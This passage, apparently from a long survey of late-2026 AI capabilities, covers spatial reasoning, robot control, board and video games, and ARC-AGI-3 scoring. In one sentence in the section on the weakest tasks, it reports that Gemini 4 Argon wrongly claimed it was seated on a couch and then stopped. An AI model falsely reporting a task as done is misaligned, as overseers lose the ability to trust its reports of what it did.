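| BOP-ASK: left or right, nearer or farther | 20 | 96.0 ± 4.2 | 98.0 ± 2.7 | 95.0 ± 0.0 | 92.0 ± 2.7 | 84.0 ± 4.2 |
| MindCube: one scene from several positions | 50 | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 93.2 ± 1.8 | 85.2 ± 6.7 | 90.8 ± 2.7 | 50.4 ± 4.1 |
| RoboSpatial-Home: arrangement and fit of objects | 20 | 85.0 ± 3.5 | 85.0 ± 3.5 | 92.0 ± 6.7 | 88.0 ± 5.7 | 92.0 ± 5.7 |
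| 3DSRBench: relations between objects in 3D | 50 | 73.6 ± 2.6 | 88.0 ± 1.4 | 76.8 ± 9.9 | 74.0 ± 3.7 | 57.6 ± 2.6 |
| MMSI-Bench: comparing several images | 20 | 77.0 ± 5.7 | 72.0 ± 5.7 | 59.0 ± 8.2 | 55.0 ± 8.7 | 29.0 ± 7.4 |
| VSI-Bench: direction, nearness and order in video | 23 | 72.2 ± 7.3 | 53.9 ± 9.0 | 64.3 ± 3.6 | 83.5 ± 8.4 | 39.1 ± 3.1 |

The ± figures are standard deviations between five runs on the same questions, so they leave out the larger uncertainty from the choice of questions. With 20 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 77% could easily score from about 60% to 95%. The small Qwen model's lead over Astra on RoboSpatial-Home is only one or two questions and could easily be chance, but the 40-point gap between them on MindCube is far too large to be.

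Gemini 4 Argon scored low on VSI-Bench partly because it left some answers unfinished. In 20 attempts at four hard questions about direction, it gave six right answers and four wrong ones, and hit a token limit before answering in the other ten. The scores also omit VSI-Bench's numerical questions, such as the size of a room. Huang and colleagues accepted only exact matches on those questions, while the official scoring gives credit for close answers, so their overall VSI-Bench scores cannot be compared with scores from elsewhere.

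Models improved quickly on MindCube. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 scored 46.0%, and the newer Qwen 3.8 Max scored 90.8%. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026), a broader comparison that includes human scores, found a similar rise. On two-dimensional spatial reasoning, Astra scored 96.0% and people scored 95.8%. On questions about three-dimensional scenes and multiple views, Astra scored 89.6% and people 94.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, from earlier in the year, scored 66.8%. The human figures come from the makers of each benchmark, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful.

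### Vision, training on text, and memory

Researchers have offered three main explanations for the remaining errors. Models may see poorly. They may have learned about space mainly from writing, which rarely records exact positions. Or they may lack the spatial memory to keep a layout up to date as they move around. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, such as a clearer view, different training or a better record of past events.

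The evidence that weak vision causes failures is strongest where a better view let the model succeed. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes Astra trying to put a flower in a vase with one robot arm. The camera on the arm's wrist never showed the mouth of the vase, and the flower fell beside it. With two arms, Astra moved the free one until its camera showed the opening, and the flower went in. This is a single task on two different robots, so it is only an illustration, but it shows that the model knew what to do and looked for the missing information when it could.

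Larger comparisons also suggest that models have trouble with vision. In Spatial-Gym, models given an image of the puzzle solved 73% fewer puzzles than models given text. Similarly, o3 had done far worse on grid puzzles shown as pictures. Rasheed and colleagues report that Astra scored 77.0% on visual recognition, compared with 98.9% for people, a much wider gap than in spatial reasoning.

Poor vision cannot explain all the failures, because models also failed on grids supplied as text. Looking more closely at an image does not reliably help either. Huang and colleagues had the small Qwen 3.5 model check its answers to 18 spatial questions using cropped, closer images. It corrected two wrong answers but changed four right answers to wrong ones. For example, when asked which side of a girl faced a car, it changed the correct answer, "back", to "left".

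Questions about another person's left and right more clearly separate a model's ability to see a picture from its ability to transform what it sees. All ten models in the arena did well at saying which of two objects was further left in a picture. But when asked about the left and right of a person in the picture, the small Qwen model got six of seven questions wrong in all five runs, whereas guessing would get about half right. The model was almost always correct about what was in front of the person, so it could see them. It probably used the picture's left and right instead of the person's, the mistake at the bottom of column 5 in the map. Gemini 4 Argon answered every question about a person's left and right correctly in every run, so not all models have this weakness.

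The best models made a related mistake when the camera moved. Huang and colleagues showed them pairs of computer-generated images and asked how far an object had moved. With the camera fixed, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon detected the movement in all 50 trials. After a large change of viewpoint, Astra missed the same movements in 26 trials and Gemini 4 Argon in 37. Neither model reported movement when there was none. They could evidently see the objects but had trouble separating the object's movement from the camera's.

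Errors in judging distance also have more than one source. Gemini 4 Argon and the larger Qwen 3.5 model both misjudged depth by about 30% on average. If three objects stand 2, 4 and 6 metres away and a model answers 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2, every answer is 30% too low, but the proportions are right, and multiplying by a single number corrects them all. After that correction, Gemini's average error fell to 6.5%, while Qwen's was still 20.3%. Gemini's layout was therefore fairly accurate but at the wrong scale, while Qwen's also had the wrong proportions.

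There is less evidence about memory. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes an October 2026 experiment in which Astra controlled a simulated robot that put blocks into a box. Astra succeeded with all four arrangements of the blocks when it had a record of its earlier actions, and with two when it did not. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempt to place it. Four arrangements are far too few to measure the size of the effect, but a missing record would be expected to cause this repetition. In Spatial-Gym, models saw the whole grid and their own path before every move and still failed, so forgetting past moves cannot have been the main problem there.

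Training on text is the hardest explanation to test, because none of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without spatial material. Such training clearly does not impose a fixed limit, since Othello-GPT learned the layout of a board from lists of moves, and Astra had reached the human level on flat layouts by September 2026. The kind of training does seem to matter. In Spatial-Gym, three models of 32 to 49 billion parameters that had practised reasoning through trial and reward solved 10.6% to 11.4% of the puzzles, while a model of similar size trained on a larger model's output solved 5.2%.

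Spatial errors seem to have different causes in different models. Weak open models make mistakes in perceiving a scene, working out its layout and imagining it from another viewpoint. In the best models of late 2026, more of the documented errors come from a limited view of the scene and a moving camera than from any general inability to reason about space.

### Controlling a robot

Models' scores on questions about a scene poorly predicted how well they could act in one. In the arena, Qwen 3.8 Max and Astra scored almost the same on spatial questions (68.9% and 69.4%). On 157 planning tasks, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place, Qwen completed 36.9% and Astra 80.3%. Some of these tasks used only text, so planning ability must account for part of the gap.

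Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported a test in which language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

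GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing the given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without disturbing a package. Because the scenes were new, replaying the movements from practice would not have been enough. The practice still counts as experience in Chollet's sense, so the result shows what a model can do after a short introduction to a robot, not when first using it.

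The models did much worse at loading a dishwasher and a washing machine. In 90 attempts at the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The piano and abacus also require precision, but their keys and beads stay attached. A plate can slip or tilt, and cloth changes shape in the hand, so the model has to keep revising its layout as it acts.

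In the RoboColiseum tests, four general models, including Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four still lost to a specialised system at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

Results also depend on how much of the robot's control the model has to do itself. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned the movements. A robot test therefore measures both the model and its connection to the robot, much as a game score depends partly on the harness.

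### The weakest tasks in late 2026

Models remain weak at tasks that need exact positions in three dimensions. In one part of the arena, they had to plot a path to move an object through a room without hitting anything. Gemini 4 Argon did best, succeeding in 42.9% of 56 scenes, while Astra succeeded in 33.9%. Astra placed both ends of the path correctly in the picture in 35 scenes, but in 21 of those, at least one end was in the wrong place in three dimensions.

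Real photographs are harder for models than computer-made scenes. When Huang and colleagues asked how a camera had turned between two images, Astra was wrong by an average of 1.2 degrees on computer-made images and about 30 degrees on photographs. Models are also weak at rebuilding a scene's full shape from several views. Rasheed and colleagues found that Astra, the best of six general models, had about 2.3 times the error of a specialised system.

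Models are even worse at handling objects, especially when contact has to be precise or one step depends on another. Claude Opus 5.5 had the arena's best overall result, completing 47.8% of 182 handling tasks. It could stack cubes but failed to insert a peg or plug in a charger, which had to end up within 5 millimetres of the right position. Astra, at 41.8% overall, completed the third of five linked goals in seven of ten sequences, but finished all five in only three.

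None of the ten models managed to steer a simulated body to a seat, such as a sofa, and sit on it. Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 centimetres of the seat and gave the command to sit in seven of eight attempts, and Astra did so in five, but neither ended up seated. In one attempt, Gemini wrongly reported that it was sitting on the couch and stopped. The models also failed the arena's five longest household jobs, each involving several objects.

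## 2025 and 2026: board games and video games

The main difficulty in board games and video games is using the rules. Most of these games come with written rules, so a model doesn't have to infer them from examples as in a grid puzzle, and it doesn't have to handle physical objects. A chess player has to know which moves are legal, keep track of the pieces, look several moves ahead and allow for an opponent who is doing the same, and should also improve with practice. A lost game doesn't show which of these abilities failed, so researchers have built tests that examine them more or less separately.

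Many of those tests predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 in September 2026. Newer models do get better at a game by playing it, which overturns one of the most discouraging earlier results.

### Legal moves and the state of the board

A model that can't work out what a move does to the board is unlikely to be able to plan. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested whether models can work this out in 35 games, including chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man and Snake. General Game Playing is a research field, with its own competitions, in which a program receives the rules of a game only when play is about to start.

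The rules come in a formal language that describes a position as a list of facts, such as "the top-left cell holds an X". Anything that the rules do not imply counts as false. A piece that nobody has touched therefore vanishes from the next position unless some rule keeps it there, and the solver has to derive the whole board again after every move. This table gives the percentage of answers that were completely correct, averaged over the 35 games:

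| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List every legal move | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the position after five moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the final position | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

If Gemini 2.5 Pro got each move right 95.6% of the time, the compounding formula would give an accuracy of about 80% after five moves. It scored 73.4%, so occasional mistakes probably explain most of the decline. The five-move task also required the model to work out the starting position from the rules, which added another possible source of error.

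Chess produced some of the lowest scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed every legal move without error in only 15% of chess positions. Listing every legal move is harder than playing legally, because a position can have dozens of legal moves and one omission spoils the answer, while a player needs only one move per turn. When the model chose its own moves from the start of a game, it described the final position exactly right in 10% of attempts, but its description overlapped with the correct one by 91.5% on average. Any answer with an illegal move scored zero on both measures, so fewer than one attempt in ten can have included one. The model might do worse in the middle of a game, because opening moves are the most familiar part of chess.

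Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score in a game called Battlebrushes had little to do with reasoning. The model gave the right position after five moves in 30% of attempts, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 100%. Pro's average overlap was also exactly 30%, so all its wrong answers scored zero. Świechowski and colleagues report that the model had identified the relevant facts but repeatedly put the brackets in the wrong places.

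In other mistakes, the models followed the usual conventions of such games instead of the written rules. The description of a farming game left out two rules that common sense would suggest, under which a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind they hold. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained errors, it identified the missing rules, but the models still applied them during the test. The models also proposed diagonal moves in Battlebrushes, which allows only four directions.

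### Renaming the terms of a game

Świechowski and colleagues also replaced the names in each game, much as Mystery Blocksworld does for a planning problem, and repeated the five-move task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 73.4% to 64.3% when random strings replaced the names, to 58.3% with numbered labels such as "term1", and to 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair". Misleading words seem to hurt performance more than meaningless ones. The numbered labels may have caused trouble because they look alike.

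The researchers call the overall loss mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS 120B. With random strings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average overlap with the correct position rose slightly, from 86.5% to 89.8%. GPT-OSS 120B's exact score fell from 38.9% to 7.9% with random strings and to 1.4% with dictionary words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss from numbered labels grew with the length of the sequence, from about 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten.

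All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the study tested no models from the GPT-6 generation. Renaming now lowers the best models' performance less in at least one related area, planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems with random names as with ordinary ones.

### Chess between general-purpose models

In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final. Some earlier games ended because a model could not produce a legal move. All eight models predate GPT-6. They played only each other, so the results are weak evidence of how well any of them would play against a competent human.

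Chess is a poor test of how models handle new problems, because the internet holds millions of recorded games and extensive commentary. A model can play a sound opening from memory, then play badly once the position becomes unfamiliar. Unusual variants are more informative. In 2023, GPT-4 did barely better than chance at judging openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

### Looking one move ahead in tic-tac-toe

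*TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find a good move without long calculation. It uses four versions of a much simpler game, tic-tac-toe: the ordinary one, a double version, one played in a cube, and one about forming squares. A program generates new positions, which guards against contamination, and checks the answers. The model reads a position and answers a question such as "Where should Bob play next?"

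Here is a made-up position in ordinary tic-tac-toe, with Bob playing X:

```
X . .
. X .
. O O
```

Bob's opponent is about to complete the bottom row, so Bob must play in the bottom-left corner. That move also forces a win, because it leaves Bob one square short of completing each of two lines, the left column and the diagonal up to the top right, and the opponent can block only one. Finding the move takes no knowledge beyond the rules, but the solver has to notice the opponent's threat, check the lines through the corner and work out how the opponent could reply.

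Mishra and colleagues found that the reasoning models of the time averaged 41% lower on these games than on MATH 500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 5% lower than on AIME 2024, a harder contest for strong American school students. Their conclusion that models good at hard mathematics often fail at simple games is based mainly on the comparison with MATH 500, where the best reasoning models already made few mistakes. The gap with AIME is small, but even similar scores are odd, because most people find tic-tac-toe variants easy and could not solve AIME problems.

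Larger models scored higher and wrote less reasoning. Most models had trouble with positions that needed a longer-term strategy. *TTT-Bench* explains that each question has only a few possible moves, so the difficulty did not come from having to search through a large number of them. The published results are from 2025 and cover early reasoning models, with no GPT-6 models included. The card-game results below suggest that newer models would do considerably better.

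### Learning a board game from its rulebook

People usually learn a board game from an illustrated rulebook, with the pieces in front of them. Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, imitated this with LudoBench, 638 questions about pictured positions in five published games. The easiest game is Kingdomino, which has a 4-page rulebook, and the hardest is Pax Renaissance, which has a 44-page one. Catan, Carcassonne and Res Arcana are in between.

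The questions come in three levels. Some need only good eyesight, such as how many crowns are visible. Others require a rule, such as how many points a player has. The hardest ask for the best play over a move or two. These are average scores for nine models, with those of hobby players who had the full rulebook:

| Type of question | Average of nine models | Hobby players |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what is on the table | 63% | 96.7% |
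| Applying the rules to it | 36% | 89.1% |
| Finding the best short sequence of moves | 8% | 82.2% |

In one Kingdomino question, a model had to score a player's land. Each group of connected squares of the same terrain scores its number of squares multiplied by its number of crowns. The player had five connected grassland squares with three crowns and one swamp square with two, so the correct score was 5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 17. The model read the picture correctly but counted only the grassland squares next to a crown, and got 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11.

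The table makes the models look somewhat weaker than they were. Their averages include runs without a rulebook, where they had to rely on what they remembered of the game. The final answers came from settling disagreements between the human players and the experts who wrote the questions, which probably raised the human scores slightly. Neither factor explains a gap of more than 70 points on the hardest questions. A text rulebook raised the models' overall scores by at most about 7 points, and Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to exceed 20% on the hardest questions in any combination of game and rulebook format.

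Peper and colleagues read GPT-4o's answers to 30 questions about the board game Pax Renaissance, checking separately whether it found the relevant rule and whether it applied the rule correctly. Without a rulebook, it recalled the rule 20% of the time. It found the rule 73% of the time with a text rulebook and 90% with pictures of the pages. When it had found the rule, however, it reached the right answer in only 56% of cases with pictures, compared with 64% with text. Overall, it got 15 questions right with pictures and 16 with text. In many of the failures, it had found the rule but misread the board.

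The newest models LudoBench tested are Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, so it has no published score for the GPT-6 generation. Newer models are better at vision and reasoning, and the 8% is very unlikely to hold for them. Cluttered game tables may still cause trouble, since GPT-6 Astra remained well behind people at visual recognition.

### Card games that nobody had played before

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) built a program that generates two-player betting games related to poker, and used it to produce 50 new ones. No model could have memorised the right play for these games, because they did not exist when the models were trained, but a model could still use general knowledge of poker.

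One of the games uses eight cards, the tens, jacks, queens and kings of two suits. Each player holds three cards and starts with ten chips. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip. The players may later choose simultaneously to press, hold or bluff, but only if someone has a pair. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king. A player who assumes kings are good, as in most card games, will misjudge the hand.

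Twelve models played more than 40,000 deals, mostly in April and May 2026. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September. Scores are in chips per game, with 0 as the average of the twelve. Astra came first with +0.72, followed by GPT-5.4 with +0.64 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with +0.63 each. Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56. Astra's score has a margin of error of about ±0.2 chips, so it may not be better than the next three.

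The gap between the best and worst models was wider in games that required looking ahead. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much the best choice in each game depended on what happened later in the deal. The gap was 1.8 chips per game in the one-third of games where it depended least, and 5.0 in the one-third where it depended most. Weaker models lost most of their chips by misjudging the strength of their hands, while the best models differed from one another mainly in games that needed planning.

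Comparing models with one another shows only their relative strength. For 27 of the games, the researchers could also calculate an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by being the only one to change. Nobody can beat an equilibrium player on average over many deals played from both seats, so the best possible result is to break even. Five frontier models broke even, to within the margin of error, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. The researchers also checked individual decisions and found that for 99.1% of Astra's, no other choice would have earned more against the equilibrium player.

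This strong result on unfamiliar games doesn't show that Astra is unbeatable. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every time to anyone who notices the habit. The strongest models have a similar weakness, because they almost always make the same choice in a given situation, whereas good poker players vary theirs. However, Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent who knew the top models' habits would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal. The hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how far from perfect the models are in those.

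The test provides little evidence of whether the models can identify legal moves, since they chose from a menu of them. The researchers also used the same software to make six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, and the models ranked in nearly the same order.

### Reasoning about an opponent

A good player can play well against a perfect opponent without any insight into that opponent, but does better against a weak one by spotting and exploiting its weakness.

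To test this, Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against simple programs with fixed strategies, sometimes giving the model a description of the program's strategy. On five solved games, they rated each model from 0, for the worst possible response to the program, to 1, for the best. With the description, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1. Without it, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way.

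The better models could therefore exploit a strategy they knew, but the evidence that they can work one out for themselves is weak. The researchers had another model grade the written reasoning. More thought about private cards was associated with larger winnings in games where those cards mattered, as was more planning in games that needed it. More thought about the opponent was not associated with larger winnings. A longer match might give a different result, because each match was a single deal with no memory of earlier ones, and even an expert learns little about a stranger from one hand. GPT-6 Astra played in the tournament, but the published comparison of known and hidden strategies covers only GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B.

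### Practice at Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues goals. The game consists almost entirely of cards and needs little spatial reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July, reported that the models did not improve.

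The models played the opening segment of the game 10 or 30 times in a row. The segment takes a person two to four hours. The models could consult the rulebook and a card database, and they could write notes to themselves. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so they could use the earlier ones to experiment. The score was the number of objectives completed, out of 21. Over 30 games, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly level, far below the 20 an experienced human player achieved.

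Epoch AI found two clear weaknesses. One was in handling fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck of 24, and the day ends when the deck runs out.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The figures fit the formula 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue), as they would if the player also drew about one card each round. The models tended to rush towards an objective and take the damage, whereas an expert deals with hostile animals and obstacles first and so gets twice as many rounds.

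The models also experimented too little. Before each game, a player builds a deck, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Even a rough classification gives 32 types of deck, based on four backgrounds, four specialities and two roles. Each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some used the same type in all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1.

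Some of the problem could have come from the harness, the software that replaces a model's record of play with a summary when the record grows too long. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the record was summarized at 250,000 tokens rather than close to the model's limit. The July tests already used the 250,000-token limit, so a badly chosen limit does not explain why GPT-5.5 failed to learn. An outside audit by Generality Labs found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

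That changed within three months. Epoch AI had recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. It reports that frontier models have performed above the median human since the release of GPT-6 Astra, and occasionally as well as the best. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the page of one of the benchmark's designers, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the problem of fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Earlier models had also played it, but none had realised how much it could do.

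Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure general skill at the game, not whether a model could find one trick. The ban is reasonable for that purpose, but it would be wrong to dismiss Astra's result as a loophole, since finding the strongest card is what a player should do with practice games.

A high score doesn't by itself show learning, because a better model might play well from the start. Epoch AI therefore compares a model's best score after eight practice games with its best score in a separate run without practice. In July the difference was close to zero or negative, but by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. These gains are still modest for eight long games. The models' weights do not change as they play, so the improvement came entirely from their notes and the summaries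 of earlier play.

### Slay the Spire and its sequel

Julian Togelius, a researcher on AI and games, and his colleagues have argued that language models play new video games badly. The early results on Earthborne Rangers fit this argument. It is a serious argument because a model that plays well only in well-documented games may be drawing on written guides. The best evidence against it has to come from games that a model could not have read much about.

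GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model from the generation before GPT-6, finished the long adventure game Pokémon FireRed, which shows that it could keep a plan going for a very long time. This doesn't answer Togelius's argument, because the game dates from 2004 and many walkthroughs describe it from beginning to end. GPT-5.6 Sol also won at Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended.

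*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes the game as a series of puzzles. In each battle, the player draws a hand of cards and spends limited energy to play them, trying to do damage and survive. Between battles, the player chooses a path on a branching map and adds cards to the deck. Death sends the player back to the beginning. A card that helps in the next battle may weaken the deck for a later one, so short-term and long-term plans often conflict.

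*AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) presents SpireClimb, Epoch AI's test of models on both games. Earlier in 2026, frontier models could barely beat the original. By October, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, Astra won 17% and the other models won almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85%.

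The original game is nearly ten years old, so models' scores on it could reflect what they had read. On the sequel, released in March 2026, Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest difficulty. This is higher than the figure for the original only because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and the best human players win about 95%. The sequel also keeps much of the original's design, so a model that knows the first game starts with an advantage, as a human fan would. Even allowing for that, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models play new games badly, since Astra played this one fairly well, though much worse than experts.

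*『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026) reports on another study of the original *Slay the Spire* at its hardest setting, which tested models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models struggled in the later part of the game because they played too safely. Caution keeps a player alive in early battles, but a player who takes no risks may never build a deck strong enough for the final ones. The models in *Earthborne Rangers*, by contrast, were too reckless. In both games, the models misjudged how much to give up now for a better position later.

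Specialised programs can play much better. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes a program that won 90 of 100 runs with one character at the hardest setting of the original game. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and learned by playing about 13.8 million times over a month on a desktop computer. It examines up to 262,000 positions for each move. Kaneko (2026), in *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*, reports that an AI called AlphaDefect wins about 80% of runs in the sequel at Ascension 10 difficulty. By Chollet's definition, a high score is much weaker evidence of intelligence when it follows millions of practice games, so Astra's lower win rate may be more impressive in that respect. However, the program in *Amber Eye* did not need a system trained on much of the internet.

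### Longer games with GPT-6

GPT-6 Astra has also finished NetHack, a dungeon game in which a single mistake can permanently end a game after many hours of play. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes the win on 21 September as the first on record by a language model. Astra won on its third attempt, in 37,140 game turns.

In January 2026, Kenny had built a harness by hand and watched several models struggle with the game. Kenny expected that a model would win only with a carefully designed harness. Astra wrote its own, including code for tedious actions and a set of files for its notes, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of it. This makes it hard to separate the model's playing ability from its tools, but a model that can build the tools it needs depends less on people to design them.

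NetHack is decades old and the run was open-book, with access to the game's source code, so Astra did not have to discover how the game works. Kenny chose NetHack because models could already explain its dangers well and still fail to act on that knowledge during a game. The win is therefore better evidence of consistent play over a long period than of learning something new.

Astra had more trouble with Minecraft, which has no fixed route to follow. In a 141-hour test, it got further than any other AI system, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. After one of the game's exploding monsters blew it up, it retreated to its potato field and stayed there for hours.

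## March to July 2026: games without instructions

On 25 March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that, unlike most of the games in the previous section, have no rulebook or years of online guides behind them. The player sees a coloured grid and, by trying actions and watching what changes, has to work out what the controls do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. For every game, at least two people out of a panel of about ten managed this. The best commercial models of that spring scored 0.5% or less.

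### How the games work

Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. Nothing changes until the player acts, although one action can set off a short animation. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on any cell. A language model receives the grid as text, at about one token per cell, so each view takes roughly 4,096 tokens.

The foundation tells players almost nothing about the games. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest explains how to submit a move. Human testers got the same prompt and list of available actions. The games' names, such as ls20 and vc33, are meaningless codes because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

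ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a few games the foundation released early. In ls20, the player moves around a map and has to change a symbol to match a goal, then bring it there. In vc33, the player adjusts the volumes of several objects until each reaches a set height.

The individual rules are simple. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists some from a game called bp35. The player's piece rises if gravity points up and the cell above is clear, and a green support disappears if the player clicks it. The researchers counted 320 such rules that a player needs to finish the 25 public games, about 13 per game.

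Every game has at least six levels. The public games have six to ten each, and *Schema* (2026), which describes a system for playing them, gives the total as 183. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial. Later levels add rules or combine earlier ones, so players have to carry over what they have learned.

Unlike the earlier ARC puzzles, these games supply no examples. Players have to produce their own by experimenting, and every experiment costs a move.

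### Checks for novelty and luck

Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that eleven developers made the games. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on people and kept 135.

Two games can look different and still need the same solution. To check for this, the foundation compared programs that solve the games. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too alike. For example, if the separate programs had 400 and 600 lines, a joint program of 500 lines or fewer would meet this threshold.

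That test compares the games only with one another. The designers also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games, which is harder to check. In successful runs, language models later compared the public game lf52 to peg solitaire, and ft09 to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours. The games as wholes are therefore new but have some familiar parts.

There are 110 hidden games, 55 in the semi-private set and 55 in the fully private set. They are harder than the public games and out of distribution. Their rules vary more and overlap little with those of the public games. The foundation designed them this way to avoid the overfitting it suspected on ARC-AGI-2. It also keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard. To show that such scores can be weak evidence, it released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying people's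 moves.

The foundation concluded that some games in the August 2025 preview contest were too easy to beat by trying things blindly. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small image-processing network that learned which actions change the screen, so it wasted fewer moves than a random player. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games and completed 18 levels, but took almost 256,000 actions.

For the full set, it ran random players for up to a million moves per game and required that they never beat any level after the tutorial. It also mapped the positions that a player could reach in each level, as far as was practical, and used a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a random player's chance of winning. Tutorial levels were allowed a higher chance, and in the first level of ls20 it is 1 in 355. Passing a first level is therefore weak evidence that a player has understood a game, while passing a later one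 is much stronger evidence.

### Scoring by the number of moves

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). For each level that an AI completes, it compares the human baseline h, the number of actions a fairly typical successful player needed, with the AI's own number of actions a:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can think or calculate for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

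Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, and an unfinished level scores 0. For a game with n levels:

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

Here is a made-up game of five levels, in which the AI completes three and fails the fourth:

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
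| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
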